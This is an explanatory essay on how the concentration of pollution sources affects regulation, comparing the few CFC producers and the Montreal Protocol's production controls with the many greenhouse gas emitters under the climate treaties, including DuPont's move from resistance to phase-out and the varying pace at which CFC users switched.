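# Few CFC Producers, Many Greenhouse Gas Emitters: How the Number of Sources Shapes Regulation

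## How pollution sources are counted and why the count matters

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that chemical firms sold for much of the twentieth century as refrigerants, aerosol propellants, solvents and blowing agents for plastic foam. About two dozen firms made nearly all of them. Greenhouse gases, chiefly carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas, come from power stations, factories, farms, vehicles and homes in every country. Governments ended nearly all authorised CFC production within about 25 years of signing a treaty on it, but greenhouse gas emissions kept rising for decades after the first climate treaty in 1992. One common explanation is that CFCs had far fewer sources than greenhouse gases.

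### The ozone and climate treaties

CFCs are so stable that they do not break down in the lower atmosphere. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs released to that date, around a billion pounds, were still in the air (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that the gas drifts up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet radiation splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂), passes it to a free oxygen atom (ClO + O → Cl + O₂), and can then attack another ozone molecule, so a single chlorine atom destroys many ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and harms plants and marine life. In 1985 scientists of the British Antarctic Survey reported very low ozone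 over Antarctica, the "ozone hole". Researchers had expected a much smaller and slower loss.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer in September 1987. It limits each country's production and consumption of the listed chemicals. It defines production as the amount made minus the amount destroyed, and consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so officials can calculate both from factory and customs records without measuring leaks. The original text required industrial countries to halve their CFC output by about the end of the century, and later revisions required a complete phase-out by 1996. Article 5 countries, developing countries with later deadlines under the treaty, had to freeze CFCs at their 1995–97 average, halve them by 2005 and stop by 2010. Richer countries pay the compliance costs of Article 5 countries through the Multilateral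 Fund, which had disbursed about $2.8 billion by 2012, according to *Addressing Global Environmental Externalities* (Libecap 2013). The protocol also bars its parties from trading the listed chemicals with countries outside it. Every UN member state has ratified it.

The climate treaties address emissions and set no limit on how much coal, oil or gas a country may extract. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 committed industrial countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5 percent below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012. It set no targets for developing countries, the United States never ratified it, and a second round of targets to 2020 covered a smaller group of countries. The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced negotiated national targets with pledges that each party, rich or poor, writes for itself and renews every five years. The parties share a goal of holding warming well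 below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and trying for 1.5°C. The agreement obliges a government to submit a pledge and report on it, but not to achieve it.

### Stages of the chain

The Montreal Protocol regulates chemicals where they are made, while the climate treaties regulate gases where they are released. This difference affects the count of sources, because a pollutant can have a handful of sources at one point in its supply chain and millions at another. Production is the upstream stage, use in manufacturing is midstream, and release by the final user is downstream.

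Suppose three factories make 1,000 tonnes of a refrigerant gas a year. Four hundred appliance manufacturers buy it and put half a kilogram into each of 2 million refrigerators. If a refrigerator lasts ten years, 20 million households own one at any time.

| Stage | Actors | Inspection schedule | Inspector-days a year | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | 3 | Monthly visit of 5 days | 180 | 1 |
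| Appliance manufacturers | 400 | Yearly visit of 2 days | 800 | 4 |
| Households | 20 million | Yearly visit, 5 homes a day | 4 million | 20,000 |

Even visiting one household in a hundred would take 200 inspectors, who would need a legal right to enter private kitchens. The factories in this example are a control point, a stage with so few actors that regulating them controls everything that passes through it.

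The three plants remain a control point only as long as nobody can smuggle the gas in or open a fourth unnoticed. A rule on plants also does not affect gas that has already left them. The 20 million refrigerators hold 10,000 tonnes, equal to ten years of output, which will leak out as the appliances age unless somebody collects it. Regulators call this stored gas the bank.

### Three measures of concentration

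Source concentration means how few actors account for most of a harmful product or emission at a stated stage of the chain. Three numbers capture it:

- the number of actors, *N*;
- the share of the largest few, that is, the combined percentage of the top one, four or ten;
- the number needed to reach half, the smallest group whose combined share is at least 50 percent.

If the invented factories make 600, 300 and 100 tonnes, then *N* is 3, the top two make 90 percent of the total, and the largest alone makes more than half. If each household has one identical refrigerator, it takes 10 million households to reach half.

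The number of firms in an industry, *N*, doesn't show how concentrated its output is. An industry of 100 firms in which one produces 60 percent of the output has the same *N* as an industry of 100 equal firms, but a regulator who wants a large cut quickly can start with that one firm. A regulator who wants output to reach zero has to deal with all 100 firms in either industry, so *N* is the measure that matters for that goal.

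All three also depend on where one draws the boundary. In the mid-1970s the American company DuPont, the largest CFC maker, had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to Maxwell and Briscoe. One firm was therefore enough to reach half of US capacity, but reaching half of world capacity took at least three, since two firms with less than a quarter each cannot reach half. The unit being counted also matters. According to Libecap, China, the United States, India, Russia, Japan, Canada and the European Union release roughly 75 percent of greenhouse gases. Emissions look concentrated when counted by government, but each government still has to get its own firms and households to emit less. Counting governments therefore helps show how many parties must negotiate, but is little help in estimating how much inspection is needed.

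### Who organises, who gains and who pays

The standard argument for why numbers should affect politics comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A successful lobbying campaign, like clean air, benefits every member of a group, including those who contributed nothing. Each member therefore has a reason to free ride and let the others do the work. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom quotes Olson's conclusion that self-interested people will not act for their common interest "unless the number of individuals in a group is quite small", or unless coercion or some other special device makes them do so.

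The size of a group affects whether any member has reason to pay for something that benefits them all. Suppose a $1 million campaign would win an industry $10 million. With three equal firms, each would gain $3.3 million, so any one of them would profit even if it paid for the whole campaign. With 400 equal firms, each would gain only $25,000, so none would pay for it alone. Split among 20 million households, the $10 million would be worth 50 cents each. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics gives two conditions that can make collective action possible, small numbers and "selective incentives", meaning rewards or penalties that apply only to those who do or do not contribute. Air pollution is a standard example of free riding, and *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses it to explain why governments compel people to pollute less. Some political scientists,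 however, dispute that free riding is the main obstacle in climate politics.

The evidence for Olson's argument is mixed. The sociologist Pamela Oliver points out that larger groups have more resources and more potential contributors, and that empirical studies often find collective action where the theory predicts none. In *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* (1998), the political scientist R. Shep Melnick notes that some American environmental organisations attract members with selective incentives such as calendars and group discounts, but that in the long run they depend on small donations from people who believe in the cause. He judges Olson's model "not so much wrong as seriously incomplete".

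Olson's argument is mainly about whether a group will act at all. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler considered what an industry would want from government if it did act. He argued that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly the industry's interests. Firms seek subsidies, limits on new entrants, measures against substitute products, and help in fixing prices. They often prefer limits on entry to cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. His examples include the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a single new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938. A production cap on a polluting chemical could similarly raise the price and keep competitors out.

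Stigler also conjectured that a more concentrated industry can put more resources into a campaign for legislation. He presented this only as plausible, and his test gave it weak support. He looked at when American states began to license eleven occupations, from barbers to physicians. In the pooled data, states licensed an occupation earlier where more of its members worked in large cities, and the size of the occupation had no significant effect. But most of the variation remained unexplained, and the link to cities disappeared when he compared licensed with unlicensed professions. Geographical clustering is also only a rough proxy for a small number of firms.

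Later economists kept Stigler's insight but qualified it. One retrospective in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, argues that Stigler "overclaims". Sam Peltzman, who developed the theory further, prefers a less absolute version, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He argues that even rules that do good on balance can favour big firms, because large companies bear the fixed costs of compliance more easily. After the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010, many smaller American banks left the market. Regulation can thus reduce the number of sources as well as respond to it.

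The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought the capture theory, the view that industries control their regulators, was misguided as a general account. In the late 1970s he sent students to study how government agencies actually worked, which led to the book *The Politics of Regulation*, according to Contemporary Thinkers' page of the same name. Wilson classified policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few parties or on many. The table combines his names for the four types, from the textbook chapter *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, with the predictions that Sverker Gustavsson (1980) sets out in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*.

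| Costs fall on | Benefits go to | Wilson's name | Politics to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Few | Interest-group politics | Two organised sides bargain, appeal to the courts and keep reopening the settlement |
| Many | Few | Client politics | The beneficiaries win limits on competition and avoid publicity |
| Few | Many | Entrepreneurial politics | Politicians or campaigners publicise an evil and have little reason to compromise |
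| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | No organised groups form and there is little open conflict |

Wilson left the last combination out of the study that Gustavsson discusses, and the prediction for it is Gustavsson's own.

A limit on CFC production looks like entrepreneurial politics, since a few firms bear the cost and everyone benefits from protecting the ozone layer. A carbon tax is harder to classify because the answer depends on which stage of the supply chain one looks at. Drivers and householders all pay a little, which suggests majoritarian politics, but a few coal and oil companies stand to lose a great deal.

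The chapter objects to Wilson's scheme on the grounds that politics determines who gains and who loses, because legislators can redesign a policy to spread its costs or concentrate its benefits. The chapter's matrix therefore sorts issues by which side has an effective organisation. Gustavsson worries about the baseline, since a production cap is a cost to producers compared with no rule but a benefit compared with an outright ban.

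Oye and Maxwell (1994), in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, applied this contrast to environmental rules. In what they call Stiglerian situations, the regulated firms gain and the costs are spread thinly over everyone else, so the firms lobby for the rules and the rules last. In Olsonian situations, the benefits are diffuse and the costs fall on a few, who fight the rules harder than the many beneficiaries defend them, so regulation is unstable. Oye and Maxwell propose compensating the losers to give them a reason to support the rules. Their conference paper *On Reconciling Particularistic and General Interests* (1993) describes this more bluntly as "buying off powerful potential losers". They add that consumers and would-be competitors bear the cost of a Stiglerian solution.

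CFC makers could be in either situation, depending on whether they had a more profitable substitute to sell. American producers, including DuPont, came to support the Montreal Protocol after years of resistance. Melnick accepts that they saw a chance for windfall profits in it, but he notes that they were slow to join and that Congress later taxed the windfall away. More generally, he warns that profiting from a rule is not evidence that a firm brought it about.

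Libecap focuses on transaction costs, which are the costs of setting up and maintaining an agreement on who cuts pollution, who pays whom and who checks. These costs rise with scientific uncertainty, differences in what the parties want, information that only some parties have, and the expectation of cheating or new entrants. He rates the enforcement costs of the Montreal Protocol low to medium and those of Kyoto high, partly because the contributors to ozone loss were visible while greenhouse gases come from nearly all production and consumption. He made these ratings in 2013, when the outcomes were already known, so they illustrate his theory more than they test it.

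His evidence from American oil fields is stronger. When several firms pump from one reservoir, each drains oil from beneath its neighbours, and all of them could gain by handing the field to a single operator and dividing the proceeds. In seven fields in Texas and New Mexico, firms took between four and nine years to agree on the shares, and one deal took at least 58 rounds of voting. In 1931 so many small producers on the East Texas field broke their output limits that the governor put the field under martial law for a time. These cases fit the idea that large numbers make agreement harder, but a small group can also deadlock if its members disagree about what their shares are worth. At Prudhoe Bay in Alaska, where a handful of big companies held the main leases, consolidation took 32 years.

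### Two predictions

These arguments lead to a claim about regulation that can be tested against history. Where a few actors account for most of a harmful product, monitoring should be cheaper because an agency has fewer sites and account books to check. Bargaining should be simpler because fewer parties have to agree on cuts and payments. Enforcement should be easier because violators are easier to identify and a regulator can afford to pursue each one. On this view, CFCs were a comparatively easy case and fossil fuels a hard one, though fossil fuels should be easier to regulate at mines and wells than at exhaust pipes.

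Olson's logic also supports the opposite prediction. Three firms facing ruin can pay for lawyers, lobbyists and friendly research far more easily than 20 million households can organise in favour of a ban. Having few sources would then make a rule easier to enforce but harder to pass, unless the firms expect to profit from it or somebody compensates them.

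## The firms that made CFCs in industrial countries

### Who the producers were

By the early 1980s, most of the world's large CFC makers were sending their annual output figures to a Washington accounting firm, which totaled them for the industry's American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association. The association's *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982) lists 20 reporting companies. Six were American, four were Japanese, two each were from West Germany, France and Britain, and one each was from the Netherlands, Italy, Australia and Canada. Union Carbide had stopped production in 1977 but stayed on the list because the accounts included its sales, and DuPont Canada was listed separately from its American parent. Without those two, there were 18 separate producers. Some had subsidiaries or joint ventures abroad, such as DuPont's in the Netherlands,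 Argentina, Brazil and Mexico.

The accounts cover CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most widely used of the gases, and add estimates for countries whose producers did not report.

| Producers, 1981 | CFC-11 (million lb) | CFC-12 (million lb) | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting companies | 632.6 | 774.5 | 1,407.1 | 84.0% |
| Indian companies | 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 0.2% |
| Soviet Union and Eastern Europe (estimate) | 50.6 | 213.5 | 264.1 | 15.8% |
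| World | 683.7 | 990.4 | 1,674.1 | 100% |

The reporting companies therefore made 1,407 of about 1,674 million pounds, or 84 percent. The Soviet bloc figure is the least certain. The Soviet Union had published its output for 1968 to 1975, which grew by 18 percent a year, and the compilers assumed that this growth continued through 1981. They assumed that Eastern Europe made 15 percent as much as the Soviet Union and that China made none. If Soviet bloc output had stayed at its estimated 1975 level of 97.9 million pounds, the reporting companies' share would have been 93 percent.

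The US share of world CFC output fell from over 70 percent in the early 1960s to 34 percent in 1984, according to *Background Factual Papers on Current Production Capacity, Use, Emissions, Trade*, which the United Nations Environment Programme prepared for a 1986 workshop. In 1986, the baseline year for the Montreal Protocol, the reporting companies made 749,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12: 372,000 in the European Economic Community, 238,000 in the United States and 139,000 elsewhere, according to McDonald's *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (1989), a report for the US Department of Energy.

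Each American firm's 1986 CFC output is public because the US government later gave each producer a production allowance equal to that output. The table adds up each firm's allowances for the five CFCs that the original treaty covered, as listed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Apportionment of baseline production allowances for class I controlled substances*.

| Company | CFC-11 and CFC-12 (thousand tonnes) | All five CFCs (thousand tonnes) | Share of all five |
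|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont | 98.7 | 165.6 | 50% |
| Allied-Signal | 58.8 | 82.1 | 25% |
| Elf Atochem | 52.9 | 52.9 | 16% |
| Laroche Chemicals | 28.2 | 28.2 | 9% |
| Total | 238.6 | 328.8 | 100% |

The names are those of later owners. Elf Atochem, part of a French oil group, had bought the American producer Racon by 1989 and was bidding for another, Pennwalt. DuPont had its largest lead in CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning electronic parts, making 73 percent of the American total.

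DuPont's share of the world market had apparently changed little since the mid-1970s. Montague's *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone* (1986) put it at 20 to 25 percent, and the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* (1988) put it at about a quarter. DuPont's American plants made only 13 percent of the reporting companies' CFC-11 and CFC-12, so the higher figures presumably include its factories abroad and its CFC-113.

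### Why the treaty counted gas at the factory

Less than 2 percent of CFCs escaped while factories were making them, according to McDonald. Most of the rest escaped during use or disposal, and the end users were "extremely difficult to monitor and control". This is why the treaty limits production, consumption and trade instead.

The United States had already restricted one use of CFCs in 1978, when federal agencies banned them as propellants in most aerosol cans. A few other countries followed. The reporting companies' output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 fell from 812,522 tonnes in 1974 to under 600,000 in 1982. By 1987 it had climbed back to 806,476 tonnes, because demand from other uses and other countries had replaced the lost aerosol demand. A cap on production would have prevented that rebound regardless of where the CFCs were used or for what.

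The negotiators could use production data that the industry had collected privately. Each company sent its questionnaire directly to the accountants, who published only combined figures so that competitors could not work out one another's output. The figures went back to 1931 and broke down recent sales by use. The companies estimated the error at about 1 percent of cumulative production, but the accountants stated that they had not tried to verify what the companies told them.

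Governments were a much poorer source of data. In 1981 UNEP asked them for data and received 13 answers, not all useful. In 1984 it twice approached non-reporting countries that it believed were significant producers, and none replied. Before the 1986 workshop it sent out more than 170 requests and got 18 replies. These came from most of the producing countries and may have covered 80 to 85 percent of world output, but UNEP called this estimate speculative. By then 21 manufacturers were reporting, and their reports probably already covered more than 80 percent of CFC-11 and CFC-12. UNEP thought that many countries, particularly developing ones, did not know how much CFC they imported inside refrigerators and air conditioners.

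The treaty limited the combined total of the gases, weighting each by its ozone depletion potential, the damage a tonne does to the ozone layer compared with a tonne of CFC-11. CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-114 have a weight of 1, CFC-113 has 0.8 and CFC-115 has 0.6. The United States produced 328,800 tonnes of the five gases in 1986, which counted as about 311,000 weighted tonnes. A country could make more of one gas and less of another as long as its weighted total stayed under the limit, so producers could keep supplying the customers who would find CFCs hardest to replace and make their cuts elsewhere.

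The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) turned the national limit into limits on companies. Its 1988 rules, described in EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1992), created production allowances and consumption allowances, each good for one kilogram of weighted gas in one control period. A company used one of each to make a kilogram, but only a consumption allowance to import one. If it exported gas, it could reclaim consumption allowances with proof of export.

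In the agency's example, a producer with 20 production allowances and 15 consumption allowances can make 15 kilograms. If it exports 5 kilograms to another party to the treaty, it receives 5 new consumption allowances and can make 5 kilograms more. The companies could trade allowances but could not save them for later periods. They had to keep records and report to the agency every quarter.

The EPA gave consumption allowances for the five CFCs to only 11 companies, all named in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Apportionment of baseline consumption allowances for class I controlled substances* (2014). Four of them were the producers in the table above. The other seven, including the American arms of Hoechst and of Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), together held about 4 percent of the allowances.

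Other industrial countries used similar methods. The EEC limited its manufacturers' production and restricted consumption in its member states. Japan required licences for making, importing and exporting CFCs, though it also made firms that used CFCs cut their emissions. Countries had to send their production and consumption figures to UNEP, which kept them confidential. Confidentiality protected firms as well as governments, because in a country with a single producer the national production figure was that company's output.

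### How the producers moved from resistance to phase-out

DuPont and other producers first responded to the ozone theory in the mid-1970s by funding a research programme costing $3 million to $5 million and urging Congress to wait two or three years for the results. DuPont pledged to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. It also warned that CFC-related industries contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people.

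Consumers and state legislatures acted before the research was settled, and in 1975 the consumer goods company Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols. Maxwell and Briscoe report that American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market because they lost the aerosol trade, and were left with too many factories. European producers kept their aerosol customers.

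In 1980 the EPA proposed extending its controls to other uses. DuPont helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users, to oppose the plan. The pressure for regulation soon eased because the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules.

The ozone hole, reported in 1985, revived the issue. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began modelling the effects of continued growth in CFC output. They found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario, and DuPont's managers accepted their advice that production should stop growing. The company waited until the Alliance had changed its position and then announced in September 1986 that it would support international limits.

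European producers suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough in CFC substitutes. They reluctantly accepted a global limit, but only one that left room for some growth. According to Robert Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, France's Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. DuPont wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years and argued that the science justified a cap on output but no immediate cut. It nevertheless supported the 50 percent cut that governments agreed to in Montreal in September 1987.

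On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to US senators that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". *Du Pont*, a paper by the campaign group Greenpeace, quotes the letter as proof that the company was still resisting. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent, and by up to 6 percent in winter. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out all CFC production. It later set a target date of the end of the century.

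In December 1988 a commission of the German parliament called for a 95 percent cut, and Hoechst, the largest CFC maker in West Germany, declared that it would end production by 1999. In April 1989 it moved the date to 1995, and Solvay, the only other producer in the country, adopted the same target. Hoechst stopped in 1994, before any other chemical company. CFCs had brought in around 200 million Deutschmarks a year, only about 0.5 percent of its turnover. Greenpeace activists climbed the cranes at its Frankfurt plant in the summer of 1989, but the company had already made its decision. Falkner attributes the decision to Hoechst's move towards more profitable speciality chemicals and its wish to avoid bad publicity over a minor product.

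The producers shared the cost of testing possible replacements. In late 1987 and early 1988 they set up two joint programmes, one to study what happens to alternative compounds in the environment and the other to test whether they are toxic. Thirteen producers from around the world founded the programmes, and membership had grown to 17 by the mid-1990s. Every firm needed the results, and a group of 13 could share the cost without much difficulty, as Olson's theory would predict.

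The producers competed to develop substitutes. DuPont committed more than $30 million to finding them in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989, the largest research effort in the industry. The most sought-after substitute was HFC-134a, a chlorine-free replacement for CFC-12 in refrigerators and car air conditioners. DuPont announced that it would start commercial production by the end of 1990, several months ahead of ICI. The market at stake was worth $2.7 billion a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, published days after DuPont's phase-out announcement.

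CFCs had two families of substitutes. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine and do not harm ozone, but they are strong greenhouse gases. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) contain some chlorine and damage ozone less than CFCs do. DuPont, Atochem and Italy's Montedison invested in both families, while ICI put most of its effort into HFCs. Government positions shifted in line with these investments. In the mid-1980s the United States had argued for strong controls and the Europeans had resisted. By the early 1990s most European governments wanted an early end to certain HCFCs, while the United States and France defended them. In 1992 the United States secured permission to use HCFCs in the air conditioners of large buildings until 2030.

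The timetables for phasing out CFCs also reflected the firms' positions. At the London meeting of 1990, the EEC proposed ending the main CFCs in 1997, which Hoechst could manage but ICI and Atochem thought too early. The United States and Japan wanted 2000, and DuPont doubted that 1997 was possible. The parties agreed on 2000.

Falkner argues that the producers had what he calls technological power, the ability to decide which innovations to develop and when to bring them to market. Governments never seriously considered running their own search for substitutes, so they depended on the firms to tell them what was feasible. In 1989 a UNEP panel that included industry experts concluded that a cut of more than 95 percent was possible by 2000. The largest producers had already committed to an eventual phase-out. DuPont's announcements in 1986 and 1988 each split the industry and let governments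 consider stricter limits.

This argument fits the choice of substitutes and the timing of deadlines better than it fits the original treaty, which the firms had spent a decade trying to prevent. Falkner accepts that the producers acted under public and political pressure and considered the treaty second-best. The producers also lost control where customers found their own solutions. For example, electronics firms stopped using CFC-113 altogether, which hurt the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business.

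### Allowances, a tax and limits on trade

The United States enforced its CFC limits mainly by shrinking companies' allowances. A company received a percentage of its 1986 baseline each year, so the EPA could reduce national output by changing one number. CFC allowances were 25 percent of baseline in 1994 and 1995 and zero from 1996, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Grant and phase reduction of baseline production and consumption allowances*. With only four producers, the agency could compare each firm's quarterly report with its allowance.

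DuPont planned to stop producing CFCs in 1994, but the government asked it to continue for another year because car makers feared a shortage of gas for existing air conditioners. Falkner describes the request as highly embarrassing for both DuPont and the government.

The shrinking allowances raised the price of CFCs, and from 1990 the United States taxed ozone-depleting chemicals, partly to recover the producers' windfall. By 1994 the tax on CFCs was $4.35 a pound, nearly half the price of legally sold gas, according to the Chemical and Engineering News' *Producers of CFC alternatives gear up for 1996 phaseout*. Sellers on a growing black market offered CFCs for less than the tax alone, so they could not have been paying it. Their gas kept prices down and weakened customers' incentive to switch to alternatives. Checking the four companies' factories could not stop this gas, because it came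 in by other routes.

The treaty dealt with producers in countries that refused to join by banning trade with non-parties. The ban covered imports of the listed chemicals from January 1990 and exports from January 1993. Parties also agreed to draw up a list of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, and to ban imports of those from non-parties. A country that stayed outside the treaty to build its own CFC industry would lose its best customers. Parties could still trade with non-parties that met the treaty's main limits.

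These rules helped the established firms as well as the ozone layer. They closed off the most obvious way for a new competitor to enter the market, and Stigler thought limits on entry were one of the benefits industries seek from regulation. Another clause let one country transfer part of its production quota to another, so multinational companies could close inefficient plants without giving up the output. In 1990 European producers also won the right to combine production across the EEC. But the treaty could not take effect until at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. By June 1989 it had 41 parties, including the EEC.

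### Why the firms changed their position

Maxwell and Briscoe put most weight on profit. The price of CFC-11 and CFC-12, adjusted for inflation, had stayed flat for more than a decade, and DuPont had to give large customers discounts. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and were harder to make, so fewer companies could compete. Buyers would not resist strongly because the gas was a small part of a product's cost. If the CFC in a $500 refrigerator costs $1, a tenfold price rise adds $9, or less than 2 percent of the refrigerator's price. Without regulation, however, no customer would pay more for a substitute that did the same job.

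A limit on supply would also raise the price of CFCs. *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, in the MIT Sloan Management Review, quotes a DuPont manager on a product's life cycle: "This is an industry where you make money at the beginning and the end."

DuPont's behaviour after 1986 fits this account only partly. A firm that wanted a ban in order to sell substitutes should have pushed for an early one, but DuPont asked for decades to comply. In January 1990 it told Congress that ending CFCs by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, a website that collects industry warnings about regulation. In October 1991 it chose 1996 as its own end date, as the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991) reported. The profit motive probably explains why DuPont preferred a managed transition to a fight, but it does not explain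 the speed of the phase-out. The gains were smaller than the company had hoped, because Congress taxed the windfall and restricted HCFCs, and some customers stopped using fluorocarbons entirely.

DuPont said it followed the science, and one of its managers testified that nobody had mentioned the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision. The timing gives this explanation some support, since the reversal came nine days after the Ozone Trends Panel reported. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry, so DuPont was well placed to judge the findings. But his membership also makes Heckert's letter of 4 March harder to explain, unless the chairman had not heard the results or was keeping to the old position until they were published.

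New evidence cannot be the whole reason, because most firms that used CFCs had the same evidence and still argued that the 1987 limits were enough. According to Falkner, the panel's report did not conclusively prove the theory or recommend any particular policy.

DuPont wanted a treaty because it feared American regulation. In 1986 EPA officials said publicly that only an immediate 85 percent cut would stop chlorine building up in the atmosphere. Steed and the head of the Alliance thought strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. A purely American law would have repeated the effect of the aerosol ban, when US producers lost sales and their European rivals did not. A treaty would bind the Europeans too and allow more time. DuPont's support depended on assurances from American officials that European producers would gain no advantage from the treaty.

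The threat of regulation continued after the treaty. In August 1988 a Senate committee was considering a bill to cut CFCs by 95 percent by 1996, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had added to the pressure by suing the EPA in 1984 to make it regulate CFCs, so the agency could not let the matter drop. There is less evidence that the producers feared being sued for the harm their gases did.

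The prospect of domestic rules seems to best explain DuPont's support for a treaty in 1986, and the panel's report the timing of the company's 1988 decision to phase out CFCs. DuPont also hoped to sell substitutes, which made both decisions less costly. Hoechst earned so little from CFCs that avoiding a public quarrel may have been reason enough.

### Whether ozone was an easy problem

Ted Parson, an environmental law professor, argues in Legal Planet's *How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout* (2026) that alternatives to CFCs "were not known and ready to go" before governments acted. He argues that industry predicted collapse as loudly as fossil fuel companies do today, and that the threat of deep cuts drove producers and users to develop replacements. Many writers on climate policy instead treat the ozone treaty as an easy case because they believe substitutes were already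 available.

Maxwell and Briscoe write that producers had identified several alternatives by the early 1980s. This differs less from the other account than it seems to, because identifying a compound did not make it ready to sell. DuPont's scientists had found replacement compounds by the late 1970s, but all of them were too toxic or too expensive to sell. A replacement also required building a plant, testing the compound for toxicity and redesigning the equipment that used it. In 1988 the industry did not expect to make HFC-134a on a commercial scale before 1993.

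DuPont's research spending is good evidence for Parson's view that regulation drove the search for substitutes. The company spent about $70 million on them in the second half of the 1970s, when it faced restrictions at home. It withdrew the funding in the early 1980s, when the threat of regulation faded, and revived the programme in 1986, when the threat returned. Falkner objects that technology also shaped the rules, because governments tightened limits as companies showed what they could do. Events after 1987 support both views. The treaty set off a race among companies to develop substitutes, and their progress made the stricter limits of 1990 and 1992 possible.

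Parson's argument shows that the technical problem was hard in 1986, but not that the political problem was as hard as the one posed by fossil fuels. CFCs brought in only 2 percent of DuPont's revenue in 1987, so the firm that most influenced the industry's position could easily survive without them. The few firms that made CFCs also had the laboratories and customers to profit from substitutes. Having so few producers made limits easier to write and check, but it would have helped much less if those firms had sold mostly CFCs.

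## The users of CFCs and the gas left in old equipment

In 1977 only ten companies made CFCs in the European Economic Community, but factories there filled 1,867 million aerosol cans. In *Social and Economic Implications of Controlling the Use of Chlorofluorocarbons*, a study for the European Commission, Kendall, Bevington and Crayston (1978) found that aerosols accounted for about 70 percent of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 sold in the Community, plastic foam for 19 percent, and refrigeration and air conditioning for 9 percent. Outside the Community, aerosols accounted for only 38 percent and cooling for 34 percent, partly because Americans were giving up CFC sprays and driving air-conditioned cars.

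### Why some users switched sooner than others

CFCs were easiest to replace in aerosols, because a propellant only has to push the contents out of a can, and propane or butane can do that. These hydrocarbons are flammable, and European rules required a warning label on cans with more than 45 percent flammable contents. Kendall and colleagues thought that five years' notice would be enough for the industry to convert and that three would be slightly too short.

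European aerosol fillers resisted controls on CFCs in the 1970s. After the Montreal Protocol, their suppliers offered them HCFC-22, which needed few changes to the filling lines. According to Falkner, the industry split when Johnson Wax and Talbec began to advertise "ozone friendly" sprays, and the other fillers then moved to hydrocarbons too. Converting plants to hydrocarbons cost more than switching to HCFC-22, but hydrocarbons were cheaper than HCFCs. By the end of the 1980s, most European countries were on course to cut CFCs in aerosols by 90 percent by the end of 1990, about three years after the treaty.

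Electronics firms used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards after soldering, and at first they insisted they could not do without it. Chemical companies agreed that it would be harder to replace than CFC-11 or CFC-12. The US military, the world's largest buyer of electronics, required its suppliers to use CFC solvents. In 1988 the telephone company AT&T and the chemical firm Petroferm announced that a naturally derived cleaner could do the job. Other manufacturers found their own cleaners or changed their processes so that the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell 54 percent, from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992. Falkner notes that the solvent made up a tiny part of the finished product's value and that none of it stayed in the product. The firms were also used to changing their methods quickly and did not see their chemical suppliers as essential to their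 success.

The cooling industry was much slower to change. Its use of ozone-depleting substances rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 tonnes in 1990, while other sectors were cutting back. Manufacturers said that no substitute would work in their existing designs. Falkner puts more weight on another explanation, their close relationship with the chemical companies. They waited for their suppliers to offer replacements, first HCFC-22 and later HFC-134a, instead of redesigning their machines around other substances.

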